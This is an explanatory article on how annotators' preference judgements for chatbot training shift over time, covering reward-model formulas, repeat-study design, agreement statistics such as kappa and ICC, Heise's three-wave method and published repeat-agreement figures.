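# How human preference judgements change over time, and what this means for collecting feedback data

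## Preference labels and the assumption that they last

A preference label is a recorded human judgement that one output of an AI system is better than another, or a rating of a single output. Companies that build chatbots buy many of these labels, mostly from paid workers called annotators, and use them to train their models to give answers people like. An annotator usually judges each item once, and the developer then treats that judgement as settled. But people often answer differently when they judge the same material again. How often their answers change, and whether they change more as time passes, affect how long a label stays useful and when a developer should ask again.

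In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to their own questions. One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Answer A, from a model with no information about the participant, gave general rules and asked what "them" was. Answer B, from the same model with notes on the participant's habits, assumed three films and proposed one an evening. The participant marked B "slightly better" and gave no reason. If they saw the same two answers three weeks later, they might pick A. Perhaps B's confident plan would now seem presumptuous, or perhaps they never strongly preferred either answer. The dataset would then list B or A as the winner depending on when the judgement was collected.

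The three-week return is invented, but ten participants in the study did come back after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again, without seeing their original choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a second verdict of "about the same" counts as a change, so outright reversals may make up less than the remaining 32%.

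### From a label to a trained model

The usual way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes the process for an earlier generation of chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. Meta gathered more than a million of these comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train a reward model, a network that estimates, as a single number, how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. Meta then sampled many answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model and trained the chat model on the highest scorers. (Later versions also went through a reinforcement-learning algorithm after this step.) Annotators take no part in this last stage, which relies instead on the reward model's scores, and those scores reflect what annotators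 thought in the week they answered.

Developers now also use labels that other AI models produce, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI labels in the latest systems. Some products still rely heavily on human comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward.

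Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1.39 gives it 80%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log s(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels.

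Nothing in the formula stands for time. A score belongs to an answer, whatever the date, and the sum comes out the same in whatever order the labels arrived, so a comparison from last year pulls on the scores exactly as hard as one from yesterday. When the operators of a public chatbot ranking explained their switch to this formula in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), they gave the fixed scores as the core difference from Elo, the chess rating system, which lets recent games count for more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the comparisons themselves, makes the same assumption. (Their alternative lets the scores depend on the date.)

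If the dataset includes both labels from the flipped judgement about the films, B over A from the first day and A over B from three weeks later, their combined loss under the static formula is −log s(r_B − r_A) − log s(r_A − r_B). This is smallest when the two scores are equal, so the reward model scores the answers alike. Equal scores are a fair summary if the person was wavering all along, but a poor one if they really changed their mind, because then they weren't indifferent on either day.

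Some researchers question whether a stable preference exists at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labelling assumes each person has a preference about a given answer and that the task captures it. They think these assumptions often fail for questions about values. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their choices, and it recommends replacing single labels with methods that have built-in consistency checks. Neither objection implies that labels get worse with age.

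### Inconsistency, drift and decay

"The judgement changed" can mean at least three things, and someone who holds a year-old dataset should respond differently to each.

Inconsistency is variation in a person's answers that would appear even if no time passed. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for it, so someone for whom A leads by 1.39 will still pick B one time in five. If asked twice, that person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which happens to equal the 68% agreement among returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The changed answers in that study therefore don't prove that anyone's preferences changed in three days, but they don't rule it out either, because the study had no second interval for comparison.

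*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used an older version of the idea, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to people's choices between short clips of behaviour. It added a fixed 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in quality. This error rate also stays the same from day to day.

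In an extreme case, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator had rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The annotator's view could have changed in the time between ratings, but such a large change seems unlikely for a simple greeting. The more natural reading, which Ghafouri and colleagues adopt, is that the annotator had no opinion of the exchange to report.

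If people's judgements change only because they answer inconsistently, a year-old label is as reliable as one collected today. Replacing it with a new label doesn't reduce the noise, but collecting more judgements does. If each answer matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers matches it about 90% of the time.

Drift is a systematic movement in a person's or a group's judgements. If a panel rates the same fifty answers at an average of 60 in January and 67 in June, it has grown more lenient, and a developer who mixes the two sets of ratings will overrate answers first rated in June. Comparisons between answers aren't affected if every score rises by the same amount, because the difference r_A − r_B stays the same and the panel goes on making the same choices. But they are affected when what people care about changes.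 If the panel slowly loses patience with long answers, the score of the longer answer falls relative to the shorter one, and close choices begin to flip towards the shorter answer.

If people's judgements have drifted since a set of labels was collected, the labels are biased, and collecting more from the same period will only estimate the old standard more precisely. The drift can sometimes be corrected for if its direction and size are known. Whether it should be corrected for may depend on why the judgements changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) distinguish legitimate changes of mind, which a system ought to follow, from the effects of tiredness or inattention, which it ought to ignore.

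Decay is a fall in agreement between earlier and later judgements as the interval between them grows. Suppose annotators repeat 80% of their choices after an hour, 75% after a month and 65% after a year. The 20% of choices that differ after an hour reflect inconsistency, and the further loss of 15 points is decay. Detecting decay therefore requires measurements at more than one interval. A steady drift in what people value will normally produce decay, but decay can also occur without drift. If some annotators come to prefer longer answers and others shorter ones, the group's average can stay the same while each person agrees less and less with their own earlier choices.

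Keswani and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models' predictions overlapped less the further apart the sessions were, over a span of at most two weeks. Many studies have found that people contradict themselves, but few have varied the interval between judgements to see whether it matters, and the evidence from those few is mixed.

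If agreement with preference labels decays, labels lose value as they age, and the owner of a year-old dataset has a reason to give it less weight or replace some of it. How much depends on how agreement falls over time. If it drops in the first week and then levels off, labels from last year are no worse than labels from last month, and discarding everything older than six months would waste money.

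### When the outputs change and the people do not

All three of these are facts about people. Old labels can also lose value even if every annotator stands by every judgement, because a label records only that an annotator preferred one answer to the other one shown. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct in any global sense. For example, a dataset might consist largely of comparisons between an answer with a factual error and one without. If the newest model rarely makes such errors, its developer needs to know which of two accurate answers people prefer, and the old labels provide almost no information about that.

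Each round of training moves the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and so away from the answers that annotators saw. *Llama 2* notes that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on the outputs of an improved chat model, so Meta collected new comparisons of answers from the latest version before each round of tuning. Lambert recommends the same practice for 2026 but concedes that the evidence for it is not well documented.

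Some of the best numbers come from Nie and colleagues, who trained four reward models in the autumn and winter of 2024, each on all the labels up to a given date. They tested each model on four batches of comparisons in which annotators judged the final answers in finished conversations. The percentages show how often the model picked the same answer as the annotator, where guessing would give 50%.

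| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on a batch less than a month newer than its own. On a second set of data, in which annotators chatted with the characters live, it fell from 60.8% to almost exactly 50%. The bottom row suggests that changing preferences didn't cause these drops. The December reward model learned from all four batches and still matched the September labels as well as ever. If annotators had reversed their standards in between, the September and December labels would have pulled the scores in opposite directions, and accuracy on September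 should have dropped. The September model also did no worse on December's batch than on October's, which would be odd if the passage of time had caused the drops.

Nie and colleagues credit the compatibility of the batches to annotation guidelines that they kept nearly constant. However, the table doesn't rule out a modest shift in people's standards. A network of this size (70 billion parameters) could in principle fit two different standards at once, if December's answers look different enough from September's to indicate which standard applies. The direct test would be to have December's annotators judge September's pairs.

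*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that, in theory, even when human preferences stay fixed, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores depend on which answers were compared, unless the formula fits those preferences exactly. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, which can happen in a group with mixed tastes. If the dataset contains only A–B and B–C pairs, the scores rank A above B above C. If it contains only B–C and C–A pairs, they rank B above C above A, and the formula predicts that B beats A 84% of the time, although the true rate is 30% in both cases.

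To tell whether people's preferences or the outputs they judge have changed, researchers have to keep one of them constant. LMSYS had to do this in 2023, after the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201 points on its ranking and the June version scored 1152, a gap equivalent to the March version winning about 57% of head-to-head comparisons. The site had replaced the March version with the June version in late June, so the two had faced different voters and different rivals. LMSYS listed a shift in the voters or their prompts as one possible explanation. It then put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, and the model did about as well as before. This is evidence against the idea that voters had simply become harder to please.

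Rankings can change considerably because of what voters see, even when at least one of their tastes stays stable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers later votes on the same site, from April to July 2025. The shares of coding questions and hard prompts rose over that period, perhaps partly because the site had changed the model that sorts prompts into categories. A new interface also let users continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer carried over to the next pair of models. Counting the votes cast after the first in these conversations lowered the score of every Gemini model. Meanwhile, the measured effect of style on people's votes stayed fairly stable.

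LMArena keeps its scores comparable across months by fixing the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points. This sets the scale but can't reveal a change in voters' preferences. If voters came to like Mixtral less, every other model would appear to improve. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or time records needed to check for such a change, since the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

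## How to measure whether a person's judgement has changed

The direct way to tell whether someone's judgement has changed is to show them the same item again and compare the two answers. Researchers who work with language data seldom do this. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational-linguistics papers in September 2022 and found 56 that reported repeat agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Many of the other papers used no annotators, but Abercrombie and colleagues still consider 56 extremely low. More than half of the 56 came from machine translation, where researchers mostly used repeats to check people's ratings of translation quality.

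Even these papers contain little evidence about how judgements change over time. Fifteen give too little information to work out the interval between the two judgements, and in most of the others annotators repeated their work within a single session. Repeating a judgement in the same session measures inconsistency but can't show whether agreement falls over weeks or months. Only two of the 56 papers were designed to compare different intervals.

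### Running a repeat study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its annotators would still make the choices they made last month. It picks some of the old comparisons, removes the original answers, mixes the comparisons in with new work and sends them to the same people. Each of these steps can distort the result.

People contradict themselves more often on close calls, so measured consistency depends heavily on which items are repeated. In their study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues wrote six repeated pairs of patients that ranged in difficulty. In the easiest pair, one patient was ahead on seven of eight features, and in the hardest, each patient was ahead on four. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 74% repeat agreement in their own experiment probably understates the figure for ordinary items. A developer who wants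 to estimate repeat agreement for a whole dataset should draw the repeated items from it at random.

Annotators shouldn't see their earlier answers. Some surveys show people what they said last time to help them recall facts such as their employment history. But people tend to accept the old answer and so report too little change, according to earlier work reviewed in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023). It also helps not to tell annotators that any item will repeat. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), scientists rated research ideas in two rounds without knowing that one idea would appear in both.

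The researcher should also shuffle the order of the items and the side of the screen on which each answer appears. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will agree with themselves 100% of the time if the sides stay fixed, and about half the time if the sides are random. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the patients' positions and the order of each patient's features. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two AI responses were, and reversed the two responses in every repeated pair.

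Both studies also included items with an obvious answer, to catch annotators who weren't paying attention. It is better to exclude careless annotators for failing these checks than for answering repeated items inconsistently, because excluding everyone with low repeat agreement also removes the changes in judgement that the study is meant to measure.

### Memory and drop-out

If the interval between two measurements is short, people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, repeated an early survey question about 20 minutes later, after an average of 127 other questions. They asked people whether they remembered their answer, then had them reproduce it or guess. Sixty percent got it right, and Schwarz and colleagues estimate that 17% of them did so from memory. The estimate comes from comparing people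 who said they remembered with people who said they had forgotten. The second group can still reproduce their answers if their opinions are stable or they guess well, so a higher success rate in the first group suggests memory.

The effect weakens over longer intervals but may not disappear. Rettig and Struminskaya asked 3,809 members of a German survey panel the same kind of question after four months. Among answers that people claimed to remember, 34% matched the original exactly on an 11-point scale, compared with 27% of the rest. People were also more likely to recall extreme answers. This could matter for preference labels, since "much better" is at the end of the scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones after three days. Some of that gap might come from memory rather than conviction.

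It's unclear how long a researcher has to wait before repeating a question. Schwarz and colleagues describe a Dutch study from 1990 in which memory effects vanished after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar topics, and after 80 minutes if they weren't. This is mildly encouraging for annotation, where people judge one similar pair after another. But in their own survey, Schwarz and colleagues saw no decline in memory as the interval grew, and a task meant to disrupt people's memory had no effect. They also cite a 2003 experiment with health questionnaires that found no significant difference in reliability between a two-day and a two-week interval.

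A repeat study can also change the judgements it measures. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) found convincing evidence that answering some questions in this long-running American survey affected people's answers in later rounds. An annotator who has chosen between two answers once may think harder about what makes an answer good, which could change their second choice.

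At long intervals, dropout is the bigger problem. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 of the 30 annotators who started finished both rounds, which were two weeks apart. Of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Elapsed time isn't the only cause of dropout, because 91% of the German panel returned after four months. That panel pays members for each survey and adds a bonus for regular participation.

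Drop-out biases the result if careless people are more likely to leave. Suppose half the annotators repeat 82% of their choices and the other half repeat 66%, for an average of 74%. If half of the less consistent group leaves before the second round, the average among those who remain is about 77%, even though nobody has become more consistent. This increase would hide a real fall of about three points. The simplest protection is to compare intervals using only the people who answered at all of them.

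### Statistics for repeated answers

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of repeated items that received the same answer both times. It is easy to understand, but the same percentage can be impressive or worthless depending on how much agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each possible answer, one multiplies the share of judgements that gave it on the first occasion by the share that gave it on the second, and p_e is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is equal to that expected by chance.

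If an annotator approves 90% of answers on both occasions, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, contains an extreme case. One annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. The same thing can happen when one person repeats a task and gives nearly every item the same label. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, repeat agreement was 74%, but the average kappa was only 0.23.

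Chance agreement is easier to calculate for choices between two answers. If the researcher labels the answers in each pair A and B at random, each label is chosen about half the time and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48.

Neither statistic distinguishes a small change from a large one. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a move to the next option counts as the same disagreement as a move from one end to the other. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for answers that are close but not identical. In the version that Rettig and Struminskaya used, two answers i and j on a scale with k points earn a credit of 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1), so neighbouring options on a five-point scale earn 0.75.

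Some papers report the size of the differences instead. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of human translation ratings, gives the average gap between an annotator's two scores, which can range from 0 (identical scores) to 100. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because two ratings picked at random would be that close 52% of the time, and more often if most ratings sit near the middle.

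For numerical ratings the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares real differences between items with everything else that makes ratings vary:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_occasions + V_error)

V_items is the variance between items, V_occasions is the variance caused by all ratings moving up or down together between occasions, and V_error is the remaining variance. This is the absolute-agreement version of the ICC. The consistency version leaves V_occasions out of the denominator, so it ignores a uniform shift. Suppose an annotator rates five answers at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 in January, then rates each ten points higher in June. The consistency ICC is 1 because the order and the gaps haven't changed, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.83.

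*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for both consistency and absolute agreement, since a higher value for consistency is a sign of systematic bias. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on which ICC formula to use for repeat studies, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its author names the formula.

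An ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the error variance is 50 and the items have a variance of 250, the ICC is 0.83 (with no shift between occasions). If the same annotator rates a set of more similar answers with a variance of 50, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though the annotator is just as careful and makes errors of the same size.

The standard error of measurement avoids some of this difficulty by expressing the error in the units of the scale:

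SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings have an SD of 20 points and the ICC is 0.75, the standard error is 10 points. From this one can work out the minimal detectable change, the smallest movement in a single rating that is unlikely to be error alone. *The Dutch Lower Extremity Functional Scale was highly reliable, valid and responsive*, a study of a questionnaire for people with arthritis, gives the usual formula:

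MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The √2 appears because a change is the difference between two ratings, and the variances of their errors add up. In the example, a rating would have to move by about 28 points out of 100 before anyone could be confident that the annotator's view had changed.

Thresholds this large are common with subjective ratings. For the scientists in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the threshold was 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Much smaller changes are detectable in a group's average, because individual errors partly cancel out. Averaging over 64 people divides the threshold by eight, so the 28 points become 3.5. Researchers can therefore show that a panel has become more lenient even when they can't identify any individual member who has.

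### What 74% agreement can mean

None of these statistics reveals why two answers differ. As in the earlier example with 80%, an annotator whose view never changes and who picks the answer they usually prefer with probability p has a repeat agreement of:

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.74, p has to be about 0.85. So someone who expresses their usual preference 85% of the time will contradict themselves on about a quarter of repeated items without changing their mind.

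Other explanations also fit 74% agreement. The annotator might be certain about 48% of the items and choose at random on the other 52%, which gives 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74. Or they might report their views without error and have changed their mind on 26% of the items. The right response depends on which explanation is true. For example, collecting more judgements per item won't reveal a preference if the annotator has none.

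Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, say the fundamental problem with repeat designs is that they measure error and true change at the same time. The simplest solution is to add a baseline by repeating the measurement so soon that views have no time to change. Keswani and colleagues did this by showing each of the six repeated pairs twice within every session, as well as across sessions.

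The baseline has to come from the same people and the same kind of items. Agreement was 68% after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and 74% after two weeks in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues. These figures don't show that agreement rises with time, because the tasks had little in common and neither study reports a baseline of its own.

### Estimating a rate of change

With a baseline and one longer interval, it is possible to put a rough number on how fast views change. Here is a simple illustrative model. An annotator prefers either A or B, and this preference flips at random at a rate of k times a day. Each time they answer, they misreport their current view with probability e. Agreement after t days is then:

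A(t) = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)² exp(−2kt)

The ½ is chance agreement. The factor (1 − 2e)² accounts for misreporting, and it is squared because misreporting can happen on either occasion. The exponential term accounts for changes of view. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, because after enough flips the current view is unrelated to the original one. The exponent includes a 2 because a second flip can restore the original view.

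Suppose e is 0.1. Baseline agreement, at an interval of zero, is then ½ + ½ × 0.64 = 82%. If agreement has fallen to 74% after 14 days, the exponential term must equal 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75, which gives a k of about 0.0103 a day. Agreement above chance then halves roughly every 34 days. But if the baseline had also been 74%, the exponential term would equal 1 and k would be zero. The 14-day result is the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether anyone's view has changed without the baseline.

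This makes the estimate very sensitive to errors in the baseline, and memory is a likely source of them. Suppose agreement at a near-zero interval would be 78% if people judged every pair afresh, but they answer 18% of the repeats from memory. The measured baseline is then 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.78, or about 82%. If the memories have gone after two weeks, the researcher will mistake the loss of memory for a change in judgement, and estimate that agreement above chance halves in 34 days when the correct figure is 63. Putting the baseline repeats late in a long session, with the sides swapped and many similar pairs in between, should reduce the problem.

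Two intervals are also too few to show the shape of the curve. Agreement might fall from 82% to 74% because views keep reversing, or because a minority of unstable preferences change within days while the rest stay the same. The table compares these possibilities with the case in which nobody's view changes.

| Interval | Views keep flipping | Agreement levels off by day 14 | No change of view |
|---|---|---|---|
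| Near zero | 82% | 82% | 74% |
| 14 days | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 28 days | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| 90 days | 55% | 74% | 74% |

A developer therefore can't extrapolate from a two-week study to a year-old dataset without at least one more measurement in between. The flipping model is also hard to believe over long periods, because it implies that after a year people's choices would match their old ones no better than a coin toss.

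### Heise's three-wave method

Sometimes no baseline exists, for example because a company has already collected its data in monthly waves. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method for separating error from change that requires three waves but no near-zero interval. The method divides each correlation between waves into reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's actual views, and stability, which is how closely the underlying views in one wave correlate with those in another.

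As Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, explains, two waves provide one correlation, and one number can't determine two unknowns. A correlation of 0.70 could mean imperfect answers about fixed views, or perfect answers about views that have shifted. A third wave adds two more correlations. If R is the reliability, S12 the stability between waves 1 and 2, and S23 the stability between waves 2 and 3, then:

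r12 = R × S12

r23 = R × S23

r13 = R × S12 × S23

Error enters every correlation once, whatever the interval, while changes of view build up from wave to wave. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from wave 1 to wave 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23)

Suppose the correlations are r12 = 0.70, r23 = 0.72 and r13 = 0.63. Reliability is 0.504 / 0.63 = 0.80, and stability from the first wave to the third is 0.397 / 0.504 = 0.79. Views have changed somewhat, but even if they hadn't, measurement error would have limited the correlation between waves to 0.80.

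The method also works for choices between two answers. If the labels A and B are assigned at random, the correlation between two waves is twice the agreement minus one, as kappa is. Under the flipping model above, waves on days 0, 14 and 28 would produce agreement of 74% between neighbouring waves and 68% between the first and last. The correlations are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36, so reliability is 0.48² / 0.36 = 0.64. This recovers the model's baseline agreement of 82% without measuring it directly.

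The formula relies on strong assumptions. Reliability has to be the same in all three waves, which may not hold if annotators get better with practice. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, note that if reliability varies, the formula gives the reliability of the middle wave. (An alternative by Wiley and Wiley, from 1970, instead requires the amount of error to stay constant.) Errors in different waves also have to be independent, which they won't be if people remember a careless answer and repeat it.

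Finally, the method assumes that views in the first wave affect those in the third only through the second. Someone whose taste changes in February and returns to normal in March violates this assumption. If many people do this, r13 will be higher than the model allows, and the method will count their temporary changes as error.

Hout and Hastings applied the method to 265 items from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. It gave sensible results for most items. Median reliability was 0.92 for factual questions and 0.66 for attitude questions, a difference that matters for preference data. But for a question about confidence in the people running the executive branch, the estimated reliability was 10, although the maximum possible is 1. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the second and third waves, so people were no longer judging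 the same thing. The estimate was impossibly high because the method divides by the correlation between the 2006 and 2010 answers, which was close to zero.

Less dramatic problems are harder to spot. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows that even minor violations of the assumption about how views change can badly bias the estimate, and that sampling error can be very large. In the worked example, if r13 were 0.58 instead of 0.63, reliability would rise from 0.80 to 0.87 and stability would fall from 0.79 to 0.67. I'd trust a measured baseline more, where one is possible.

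The method also can't detect a change that moves everyone equally, because correlations depend only on people's relative positions. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of people with "hardly any" confidence in banks rose from 15% to 42% in the same survey. Yet average stability from one wave to the next was 0.72, because the people with the most confidence at the start tended to remain the most confident. If all the annotators on a panel became much more lenient by the same amount, their measured stability could still be perfect.

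### Anchor items

To detect a shift in raters' standards, a researcher can include the same item, called an anchor item, in every wave of ratings. Because the item doesn't change, a rise in its average rating probably means the raters' standard has moved.

Suppose a developer's January model gets an average rating of 63 and its June model gets 70. The apparent improvement is seven points. But the same annotators also rated an old answer in both months, and its average rose from 60 to 64. Subtracting the anchor's change leaves an improvement of three points:

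corrected change = (70 − 63) − (64 − 60) = 3

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to test whether a system for generating research ideas had improved. In each of two waves, scientists rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that was the same in both waves. The researchers subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the human-written idea from that scientist's second-wave ratings of the AI ideas. They also estimated the correction with a statistical model.

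The subtraction is only right if the shift in standards affects the anchor and the other items equally. If annotators have become less patient with long answers, their ratings of a short anchor won't show it. Using several anchors of different lengths, topics and quality would make such a shift easier to detect and would also reduce noise. With a standard error of measurement of 10 points, one person's rating of a single anchor will typically differ by about 14 points between waves through error alone. Averaging ten anchors cuts this to about 4.5 points if the errors are independent.

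An anchor can also fail if annotators recognise the item and repeat their old rating, which would hide a real shift in their judgement. If the surrounding answers have improved, annotators may rate the anchor lower by comparison, and subtracting that drop from the change in the other ratings would exaggerate the improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully isolate this kind of contrast between waves.

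For choices between two answers, the anchor should be the same pair of answers each time. How lenient people are overall doesn't affect such choices, so a change in the share who prefer one answer suggests that people now value different things.

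## How often annotators contradict their earlier labels

Annotators who relabel short texts after two weeks change about a quarter of their answers. The experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, cited earlier for its 74% repeat agreement, gives the fullest breakdown. Sixteen American crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then repeated all 200 two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive; whether a text was positive, negative or objective; whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether a word referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not).

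| Task | Possible labels | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Abercrombie and colleagues found higher repeat agreement on the tasks with two labels than on those with three. They had expected people to be more consistent on the two social tasks (offence and sentiment) than on the two linguistic ones, but the results didn't follow that pattern. Chance may explain some of the difference between two and three labels, because someone who picks at random repeats their earlier choice half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three.

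Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels only 7.5 percentage points more often than they agreed with each other. Two annotators gave different labels to 33% of the items, and a single annotator who labelled the items twice gave different labels to 26%. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators could therefore be inconsistency within each of them.

All sixteen annotators were inconsistent, so a few careless workers can't explain the result. The least consistent annotator repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across annotators. If all sixteen had been equally consistent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points over 200 items. The choice of items probably matters more, since Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

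They also tried to use the two kinds of agreement to classify items. If people disagree with each other but each sticks to their own answer, the item should be a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, it should be ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers then read the items and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks bore no significant relation to either kind of agreement. On some tasks the two researchers barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.02 for reference, and the highest was 0.47, for entailment). The idea may still be right, but nobody has shown that a reader can tell from the items themselves which ones people will change their minds about.

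### The same figure for hate speech

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found almost the same rate with texts not selected for disagreement. Native German speakers fluent in English judged whether 96 texts, half in German and half in English, were hateful. They judged them again two to eight weeks later, with half the texts switched to the other language. Among the 22 people who passed every attention check, repeat agreement was 74.5% and kappa was 0.49. Switching the language didn't lower agreement, which was 76.9% for the switched texts and 72.3% for the rest.

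The annotators differed widely here, repeating between 20% and 91.6% of their labels. Random guessing between two labels would repeat about 50%, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the 20%. The annotator with the lowest score may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the worst texts hateful in the other. The attention checks wouldn't have caught this, because they were blatant hate speech that strict and lenient judges would both label correctly. Excluding this annotator raises the average to about 77% for the other 21.

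Majority labels were more stable than individual annotators' labels. Abercrombie and colleagues took the majority label for each hate-speech text in each round, and 88.4% of these labels stayed the same. Individual changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the majority usually flips only when the vote was close. Even with 22 people voting, about 11 of the 96 texts changed from hateful to not hateful or the reverse. Individual changes cancel out much less when a developer buys only one to three labels per item.

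Training and supervision may make annotators more consistent. The same paper cites an earlier project in which closely supervised experts labelled abusive language with a repeat kappa of 0.89. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared experts with non-experts on a harder task. Their 25 annotators read dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques the person used. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labelling about 174 others, and then relabelled the first 30 from scratch.

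On average across techniques, annotators kept 65% of their earlier labels. The rate was 74.5% for "flattery" and 40.8% for the vaguer "liking". Markiewicz and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.51 for the psychologists and communication experts and 0.39 for the teachers, parents and teenagers. Agreement between annotators was lower, at about 0.32 overall.

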